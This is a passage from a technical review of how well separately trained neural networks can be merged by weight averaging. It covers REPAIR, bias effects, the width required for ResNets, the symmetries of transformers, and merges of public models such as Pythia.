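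For matched ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, REPAIR raised the midpoint accuracy from 66.0 to 94.1 per cent, compared with 95.5 per cent for the original networks. In the VGG networks with 11 to 19 layers, the barrier grew with depth before REPAIR and was small and roughly flat after it. This is the best evidence that shrinking activations cause much of the harm from depth, at least at these depths.

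The kind of normalisation also matters, because batch normalisation, with its stored statistics, passes on whatever shrinkage it receives, while layer normalisation undoes some of it at every layer. At 8× width, a merged ResNet-20 with batch normalisation classified 32.3 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly before REPAIR and 94.4 per cent after. With layer normalisation, the figures were 90.3 and 93.2 per cent. Jordan and colleagues conclude that Ainsworth and colleagues reached a zero barrier without correction because they had switched to layer normalisation. However, individual ResNet-20 networks were about one percentage point less accurate with layer normalisation than with batch normalisation.

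Jordan and colleagues found that the loss barrier fell with width in every case they tested, with or without REPAIR. They widened ten-layer perceptrons from 32 to 2,048 neurons per layer and ResNet-20 from 1× to 16×, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. With REPAIR, the barrier for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 dropped below 0.05 at 16×. Since REPAIR restores the variance at every width, width must do more than prevent the variance from collapsing. Restoring a channel's variance amplifies its signal, but it can't bring back the parts that cancelled when two poorly matched neurons were averaged. Wider networks may lose less of the signal to this cancellation.

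A corrected network also no longer lies on the straight line between A and the reordered B, as Jordan and colleagues acknowledge. A low barrier after REPAIR is therefore weaker evidence for LMC than a low barrier without it.

### When biases drown out the input

Shrinking alone need not hurt a classifier. Averaging very wide networks as trained also shrinks their scores, but the predicted labels stay the same. Something else must therefore go wrong in the networks that collapse.

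Qu and Horvath trace the damage to the neurons' biases. They split a layer's output into a part that depends on the image and a part that doesn't. In a network without ReLU, the first part is the image multiplied by all the weight matrices up to that layer, and the second comes entirely from the biases. If merging scales every weight matrix by 0.9, the image's contribution after 20 layers has been multiplied by 0.9 twenty times, but the contribution of a bias added at layer 19 has been multiplied by 0.9 only once.

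Suppose that each of 20 layers multiplies its input by 1 and then adds a bias of 0.1. If the network's input is 1, the input contributes 1 to the output and the biases contribute 2. If merging cuts each multiplier to 0.9 and leaves the biases unchanged, the input contributes about 0.12 and the biases about 0.88, so the biases' contribution goes from twice the input's to about seven times the input's. In a classifier, the biases' contribution favours the same classes whatever the image shows.

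Qu and Horvath observed what they call the vanishing feature in eight-layer networks without ReLU, trained on MNIST. In the merged model, the part of a layer's output that depended on the image shrank towards zero, and in the last layers it was smaller than the constant part. For ordinary networks, they defined the constant part as the output for an all-zero image, and again found that the merged model's output hardly depended on its input.

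Their diagnosis suggests that REPAIR can backfire because it adds a constant, the average mean, back to each channel. They tested a variant called RESCALE, which corrects only the standard deviation. They also varied how much of the two VGG-16 networks they merged, keeping the first layers separate, combining their outputs, and passing the result through merged versions of the remaining layers. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. The original networks scored 91.9 and 91.7.

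| Layers merged, out of 14 | Averaged as trained | Matched | Matched, with REPAIR | Matched, with RESCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 10.0 | 46.5 | 39.1 | 84.7 |
| 11 | 10.0 | 62.4 | 40.0 | 86.8 |
| 8 | 10.9 | 85.8 | 50.6 | 90.9 |
| 6 | 26.4 | 91.2 | 87.4 | 92.4 |
| 2 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 |

This is close to a depth sweep within a single architecture. Merging the last two layers did not hurt the result even without matching, and merging each further group of layers made it worse. But the last layers of VGG-16 are also its widest, so the experiment can't separate the effect of merging more layers from the effect of their width. Leaving eight layers unmerged adds only 20 per cent to the number of weights, because the early layers are small, but 67 per cent to the computation.

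REPAIR made the fully merged VGG-16 worse here, whereas Jordan and colleagues found that it nearly removed the barrier in networks of the same kind. Weight decay may explain the difference. Jordan and colleagues trained their VGG networks with a weight decay of 0.0005, while the networks here had 0.0001. The stronger setting lowered the barrier in Qu and Horvath's own tests. It may help neurons match better, which would leave more of the image's signal for REPAIR to amplify.

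REPAIR remained the best correction for networks with skip connections and for ImageNet. Skip connections make merging easier because averaging doesn't shrink the signal that bypasses the weights. Adding them to small networks without ReLU generally improved the merged models. Skip connections may be why merging 50-layer ResNets isn't hopeless, even though the merged networks would have almost no signal left under the simple variance rule.

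### ResNet-50 on ImageNet

ImageNet is the hardest test in this literature of networks trained separately from scratch, and none of the studies below brought the barrier to zero there by averaging weights. Ainsworth and colleagues found that matching left a third of the barrier between their ResNet-50 networks, and guessed that wider networks would remove the rest. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of ResNet-50 networks that were matched and then merged.

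| Source | Width | Method | Merged model | Originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ito and colleagues | 1× | weight matching | 40 | 76 |
| Jordan and colleagues | 1× | correlation matching | below 1 | 76.6 |
| Jordan and colleagues | 1× | correlation matching and REPAIR | 56.5 | 76.6 |
| Jordan and colleagues | 2× | correlation matching and REPAIR | 64.2 | 77.1 |

Doubling the width shrank the gap from 20.1 to 12.9 points, so the guess was right about the direction. If every further doubling cut the gap by the same proportion, a 16× ResNet-50 would still have a gap of more than three points, despite having several billion weights. Two measurements are too few for a reliable forecast, but they suggest that closing the gap through width alone would require a very large network.

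It is unclear how much of the remaining barrier comes from depth. Jordan and colleagues attribute the barrier to the difficulty of the task. By their count, the last block of a standard ResNet-50 is 1,024 channels wide, the same as in a 16× ResNet-20, which merges almost perfectly on CIFAR-10. But ResNet-50 also has 30 more layers, so this comparison changes both task and depth. A comparison within ImageNet is some evidence against depth as the cause. After REPAIR, ResNet-18 reached only 41.1 per cent accuracy and had a larger barrier than ResNet-50, which is deeper but also has wider layers.

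*PLeaS* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2024) improved on averaging by computing new weights for the merged network one layer at a time. It first matched the neurons of two ResNet-50 networks, A and B, by their activations. For each layer, it then added the activations of A and the reordered B, and used ordinary least squares to find the weights that best mapped this sum to the corresponding sum at the next layer. Each layer is therefore fitted to full-size activations, which should stop the shrinkage from building up.

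The merged network reached 63.1 per cent on ImageNet, compared with 77.5 per cent for a single network. This was over nine points better than Git Re-Basin at the same size, and about the same as Git Re-Basin applied to networks of double width. When Nasery and colleagues merged only the neurons that matched best and kept the others from both networks side by side, a merged network 1.4 times the size of one original came within two points of the original accuracy. So adding a little width at merging time helped more than doubling the width during training. But these networks don't lie on the line between A and B, so we can't infer the loss barrier from their accuracy.

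### Errors that grow from layer to layer

Ferbach and colleagues explain the effect of depth in a different way in *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport*. Their proof follows the mean squared gap between the activations of A, the reordered B and the merged model on one side, and a shared set of reference activations on the other. If the gap at one layer is at most E, the gap at the next layer is at most

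2C × E + (a new term for the mismatch between the paired neurons of that layer),

where C limits how strongly the layer's weights can amplify their input. With C = 1, an early error can double at every layer, which makes it about a million times larger after 20 layers. The early layers must therefore match extremely closely, which adds to the width that the theorem requires.

The bound allows for the worst case at each layer, and it applies only when paired neurons nearly coincide, where variance hardly collapses. The proof and Jordan and colleagues' measurements therefore describe two separate ways that depth can harm merging, both of which weaken as matching improves.

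### The width each network needed

The table lists the smallest widths at which experiments found little or no barrier, or otherwise the smallest barrier they found. The number in a network's name is its number of layers. "Kept apart" refers to Ito and colleagues' reordering, which stops the two networks from interfering. Those results, and the results for networks averaged without reordering, depend on strong weight decay. Barriers given in points are drops in test accuracy.

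| Network and data | Source | How merged | Width | Barrier left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron (3 hidden layers), MNIST | Ainsworth and colleagues | weight matching | 512 neurons | none |
| Perceptron (3 hidden layers), MNIST | Ito and colleagues | as trained | 8,192 neurons | 0.5 points |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | Ito and colleagues | as trained | 16× | 1.3 points |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | Ito and colleagues | kept apart | 1× | none |
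| VGG-11, CIFAR-100 | Ito and colleagues | kept apart | 2× | 1.0 points |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Ainsworth and colleagues | weight matching, layer normalisation | about 4× | loss barrier near 0 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Jordan and colleagues | correlation matching and REPAIR | 1× | 1.5 points |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Ainsworth and colleagues | weight matching, layer normalisation | 32× | loss barrier near 0 |
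| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Jordan and colleagues | correlation matching and REPAIR | 16× | loss barrier below 0.05 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Ito and colleagues | as trained | 32× | 2.7 points |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Ito and colleagues | kept apart | 16× | none |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | Ito and colleagues | kept apart | 32× | 1.3 points |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Jordan and colleagues | correlation matching and REPAIR | 2× (widest tested) | 12.9 points |

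The width multiplier needed for merging does not rise steadily with depth. ResNet-18 merges at standard width, while ResNet-20, with only two more layers, needs 16×, mostly because the standard ResNet-20 is so narrow. ResNet-18 has 512 channels in its last layers, as many as an 8× ResNet-20. The matched networks on CIFAR-10 needed between 512 and 2,048 channels in their widest layers.

The merging method and the data affect the required width at least as much as depth does. For VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, the required width fell from 16× to 1× when Ito and colleagues chose a permutation to keep the networks apart. On the harder CIFAR-100, it rose to 2×. Even with newer training recipes, the matched ResNet-20 networks that Kiss and colleagues tested in 2026 still had large barriers at the ordinary widths of 1× and 2×.

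None of these widths guarantees that Bayesian networks will merge well. In a Bayesian network, each weight has a mean and a standard deviation, and the prediction is an average over many random draws of the weights. *Width Can Connect Posterior Means Without Connecting Bayesian Predictions* (November 2026) reports that widening a ResNet-20 from 1× to 8× sharply lowered the calibrated barrier between networks built from the means alone, apparently without matching. But the averaged predictions at the midpoint stayed near chance, with about the same barrier as at 1×. Random draws add noise to the weights of every layer, and the extra width did not make the merged model robust to that noise.

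Entezari et al. and Jordan et al. each varied depth at a fixed width and width at a fixed depth, so their results don't show how much extra width would offset each additional layer. There is also little evidence on very deep networks. Nasery et al. merged ResNet-101 networks that started from different random weights, but they had fine-tuned them on different sets of images. At intermediate sizes of the merged network, their partial merging was up to six points more accurate than ZipIt!, an earlier method that also leaves some layers unmerged. They did not vary the width of the networks they trained, so their results show that networks this deep can be partly merged, but not whether widening them would help.

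## Transformers and language models

Nobody appears to have run a controlled width sweep on separately trained transformers. The sweeps described so far all used perceptrons and convolutional image classifiers, and Ito and colleagues leave larger models and other kinds of data to future work. The closest substitute is a comparison of public models of different sizes, whose results agree with the ResNet sweeps but could be explained by something other than width. People routinely merge fine-tuned copies of one language model, but those copies start from the same pretrained weights rather than being trained separately.

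### Why reordering neurons is not enough

A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), or an image into patches. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. The length of this list, the hidden size, is the main measure of a transformer's width. Each layer has an attention part, in which several heads compare tokens and copy information between them in parallel, and a feed-forward part, which is a perceptron with one hidden layer, usually two to four times as wide as the residual stream. Before each part, a normalisation step rescales the numbers in the list to a standard scale.

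Permutation symmetry covers the neurons of the feed-forward part. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, describe further symmetries in the other parts:

- **The order of the heads.** The layer adds up the heads' outputs, so their order makes no difference.
- **The weights inside a head.** A head scores pairs of tokens using the product QKᵀ of two weight matrices, the queries Q and the keys K. For any invertible matrix M, replacing Q by QM and K by K(M⁻¹)ᵀ leaves the product unchanged. The matrices that decide what the head copies, the values V and the outputs O, have the same freedom.
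- **The coordinates of the residual stream.** RMSNorm, a common normalisation, divides a list by its root mean square. Rotating or reflecting the list doesn't change its length, so the normalised list simply rotates with it. If every layer writes in rotated coordinates and undoes the rotation when it reads, the network computes the same function. LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean, can be rewritten exactly in this form.

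Hidden ReLU neurons can't be rotated freely in this way, because rotating before ReLU can give a different result from rotating after it. For example, rotating (1, −1) by 90 degrees and then applying ReLU gives (1, 1), but applying ReLU first gives (1, 0), which rotates to (0, 1).

Suppose network B is a copy of network A with the sign of every number in the residual stream flipped, so the two compute the same function. Where A writes (1, 2) to the stream, B writes (−1, −2), and the average is (0, 0). Swapping B's two coordinates gives (−2, −1) and an average of (−0.5, 0.5), which is no better. Rotating B's stream by 180 degrees recovers (1, 2) exactly.

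A transformer's method of encoding word order can remove some of these symmetries. Many current language models use rotary position encoding, which rotates the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on the token's position. Because this rotation comes between Q and K, most invertible matrices no longer cancel. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) proved in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that the matrices that still cancel act on a head's coordinates in pairs, rotating and scaling each pair. In a head with 64 coordinates, this leaves 64 adjustable numbers for the queries and keys instead of 4,096. The symmetries of the values and outputs are unaffected.

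### Matching small transformers

Early attempts lowered the barrier between transformers but did not remove it. Imfeld and colleagues (2023) extended optimal-transport matching to attention heads and residual connections, and Verma and Elbayad (2024) matched BERT models by the correlation between their activations. Theus and colleagues then reached a barrier of zero in small vision transformers, a result that Kiss and colleagues credit as the first demonstration of linear mode connectivity for transformers.

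The vision transformers had 6 layers, 8 heads and a hidden size of 256, and were trained from four seeds on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Theus and colleagues also trained two small GPT-2-style language models on BookCorpus, a collection of books, with 6 layers, 8 heads and a hidden size of 512. Their most successful method, learned matching, resembles the straight-through estimator:

1. Use weight matching to find permutations for the heads and feed-forward neurons, and one orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) for the whole residual stream. The best orthogonal matrix for given weights has an exact formula.
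2. Merge A with the transformed B, giving B a random share between 0.4 and 0.6, and compute the loss on a batch of training data.
3. Adjust the permutations and the orthogonal matrix to lower that loss, replace the results with the nearest valid ones, and repeat with the next batch.

The table gives the loss barriers. "Permutations only" means learned matching with a permutation in place of the orthogonal matrix.

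| Method | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2 style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, permutations only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Permutations alone left a clear barrier in all three cases, so the rotation of the residual stream matters. Learned matching barely changed the permutations that weight matching had found and made only small corrections to the orthogonal matrix. But it removed the barrier within two passes through the data when it started from the weight matching solution, and still left a barrier after 15 passes when it didn't.

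These networks reached a zero barrier at a modest width, but this result is weaker than LMC after permutation because the method tunes the rotation on training data to lower the merged model's loss. A 256-dimensional rotation has 32,640 adjustable numbers. Tran and colleagues also note that for networks with LayerNorm, the straight line connects rewritten versions of the networks, which makes this a variant of LMC.

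Theus and colleagues trained vision transformers at a second hidden size, 512, but only to merge them with the 256-wide ones. A narrow residual stream can be padded with zeros to fit a wider one without losing information. For example, (3, 4) becomes (3, 4, 0, 0), which has the same Euclidean norm. Its root mean square is smaller, but multiplying the next weights by a constant corrects for that. When they merged the two sizes, the loss rose near the smaller network, and they found a zero-barrier path only by restricting the merge to mixing weights that favoured the larger one. The experiment shows that networks of different widths can be partly merged, but not whether two 512-wide networks merge more easily than two 256-wide ones.

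### Harder data and partly retrained networks

Tran and colleagues matched attention heads without using data. They ordered the heads by solving an assignment problem, then found the best invertible matrices for each pair. Their models had 1 to 12 layers and 2 to 16 heads. The number of heads does not measure width, because adding heads normally divides the same hidden size into smaller parts.

In most of their experiments, the two networks shared nearly all their weights. They reset one part of a trained network, such as its first attention layer, retrained only that part from different seeds, and merged the results. For six-layer models with a new first attention layer, the full method left 7 to 12 per cent of the barrier that plain averaging produced. Reordering the heads alone left 62 to 91 per cent of the loss barrier, so the matrices inside the heads matter too.

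When they reset all the attention and feed-forward layers, LMC appeared only on small datasets. It did not appear on ImageNet or on three large text collections, regardless of the seed or the order of the attention heads. They suggest that larger datasets and models make the loss landscape too complex for LMC, but acknowledge that a better matching method might find it.

Mixture-of-experts models add further symmetries. They replace a feed-forward network with several smaller ones, the experts, and a gate that weights the experts' outputs for each token. Reordering the experts together with their gate scores, or adding the same amount to every score, leaves the model's output unchanged. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2025) found LMC in several such models after matching the experts.

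### Public models of different sizes

Li and Shen (2026) come closest to a width comparison in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*. They merged pairs of public models with the same architecture, including Pythia language models of many sizes. They began with weight matching, then tuned the orthogonal matrix, an overall scale and the matrices inside the attention heads to lower the loss along the line between the two networks. They transformed both networks instead of one. They proved that this adds no new possibilities, but it made the search easier and lowered the loss barrier.

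Each barrier below is the peak loss minus the mean loss of the two original networks, measured on ImageNet for the vision transformers (ViT) and on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, for the language models.

| Model | Layers | Hidden size | Barrier as trained | Barrier after matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Small | 12 | 384 | 6.58 | 1.11 |
| ViT-Base | 12 | 768 | 6.57 | 0.82 |
| ViT-Large | 24 | 1,024 | 6.47 | 0.66 |
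| Pythia-14M | 6 | 128 | 9.89 | 0.86 |
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 512 | 5.90 | 0.06 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 768 | 6.28 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 2,048 | 4.60 | 0.23 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 1,024 | 4.99 | 0.37 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 5.91 | 0.19 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 3.74 | 0.18 |
| HuggingFace 1.8B | 24 | 2,048 | 7.50 | 0.55 |
| OLMo-7B | 32 | 4,096 | 8.10 | 1.53 |

Three comparisons change the hidden size within one family while keeping the number of layers the same: ViT-Small with ViT-Base, Pythia-14M with Pythia-70M, and Pythia-410M with Pythia-1.4B. In each comparison, the wider model had the lower barrier after matching. This fits the ResNet results, but there is only one pair of networks at each size, so it is unknown how much the barrier varies by chance. Larger models also perform better, so accuracy could explain part of the trend.

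Other factors can matter more than width. Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B have the same depth and hidden size, but OLMo's barrier is more than eight times as high. The two HuggingFace models have the same depth and hidden size as Pythia-1.4B, but their barrier is nearly three times as high. They differ from Pythia-1.4B in their training data, among other things. One HuggingFace model was trained on filtered educational web pages and the other on the Pile, a mixed text collection. In each Pythia pair, one model was trained on the Pile and the other on a version of it with duplicates removed.

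The barriers also make the merged language models look better than they are. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. The two Pythia-6.9B models had perplexities of about 13 on WikiText. Perplexity fell to 9.7 a tenth of the way along the line between them, then rose to 15.7 at the midpoint. The plain average shows no such dip. The dip probably appears because Li and Shen tuned the matching on WikiText, which can adapt the networks between the two ends to that kind of text but can't change the ends themselves. Measured from the bottom of the dip, the loss rises by 0.48, not 0.18. On this measure the wider model still does better in both Pythia comparisons, but its advantage is smaller. The loss rises by about 0.94 for the 14M model and 0.48 for the 70M model, and by about 0.70 for the 410M model and 0.55 for the 1.4B model.

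Merging also reduced accuracy on other tasks. On SciQ, a science quiz, the original Pythia-1B answered 83.9 per cent of questions correctly and the merged model 64.4 per cent. The merged ViT-Large was 69.4 per cent accurate on ImageNet at its worst point, compared with 85.8 and 83.0 per cent for the original models.

Weight matching alone barely lowered ViT-Base's barrier, from 6.57 to 6.50, and raised Pythia-410M's from 4.99 to 5.65. Tuning on the loss removed most of the barrier in these models, which suggests that the earlier failures on ImageNet and large text collections came at least partly from matching without data.

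### Averaging wide transformers as trained

In the "as trained" column, very wide transformers show no sign of merging without matching. The barrier fell from 9.89 to 5.90 between the two six-layer Pythia models, but rose from 4.99 to 5.91 between the two 24-layer ones. The merged Pythia-6.9B, which has a hidden size of 4,096, had a perplexity of 558. Li and Shen did not calibrate the temperature, which would lower some of these losses, but all three merged vision transformers had chance accuracy, about 0.1 per cent, at the midpoint.

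These models don't give a fair test of Ito and colleagues' result, which depended on strong weight decay. But there is also reason to expect attention to behave differently from ReLU layers. Suppose the heads in the same position in A and B don't interfere at all. Averaging halves both Q and K, so the merged head's scores are a quarter of the sum of the two heads' scores. Softmax then turns the scores into shares of attention. If A's head scores two tokens 4 and 0, it gives the first 98 per cent of its attention. If B's head scores both tokens 0, the merged scores are 1 and 0, and the first token gets only 73 per cent. The merged head's output is therefore not a scaled sum of the two heads' outputs, and no constant applied to the final scores can correct this.

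### Curved paths in newer models

Two studies from 2026 extend mode connectivity to other optimisers and other kinds of model, but the low-loss paths they found are not straight lines between the networks as trained.

Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, compared AdamW, the standard optimiser for language models, with Muon, a newer one that works on whole weight matrices. With weight decay, AdamW limits the size of each weight in its final solutions, and Muon limits each matrix's largest singular value. Zhang and colleagues proved that, under each limit, the solutions that fit the data exactly form one connected set if the network is a two-layer ReLU network and wide enough.

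For Muon, a width of four times the number of activation patterns is sufficient, where an activation pattern is a set of training examples on which a neuron can be active. One hundred points in the plane give about 200 patterns, so about 800 neurons are enough. The proof merges neurons that share a pattern, which frees neurons for moving between solutions. This can fail in narrow networks, and Zhang and colleagues built an example in which AdamW and Muon reach zero-loss solutions that no zero-loss path connects.

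They also trained GPT-2 models, some with AdamW and others with Muon. The straight line between two models had a substantial loss barrier even when the same optimiser had trained both, but they found other paths with low loss. The pattern of singular values stayed the same along paths between models trained with the same optimiser, and changed gradually along paths from an AdamW model to a Muon model. The theorem involves width, but the GPT-2 experiment did not compare models of different widths.

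Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, connected a pair of diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, and a pair of small models that match images to captions. The models in each pair differed only in their random seed, and the neurons were not matched. They built each path in small steps. At each step, they moved some layers slightly towards the other network, rescaled the weights to their original variance, and retrained until the loss was low again. The method failed when they moved all the layers at once or retrained with SGD instead of Adam.

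The result is a chain of retrained networks, so it does not show whether the networks at its two ends could be averaged. Yao and colleagues connected one pair of each kind of model and did not compare widths.
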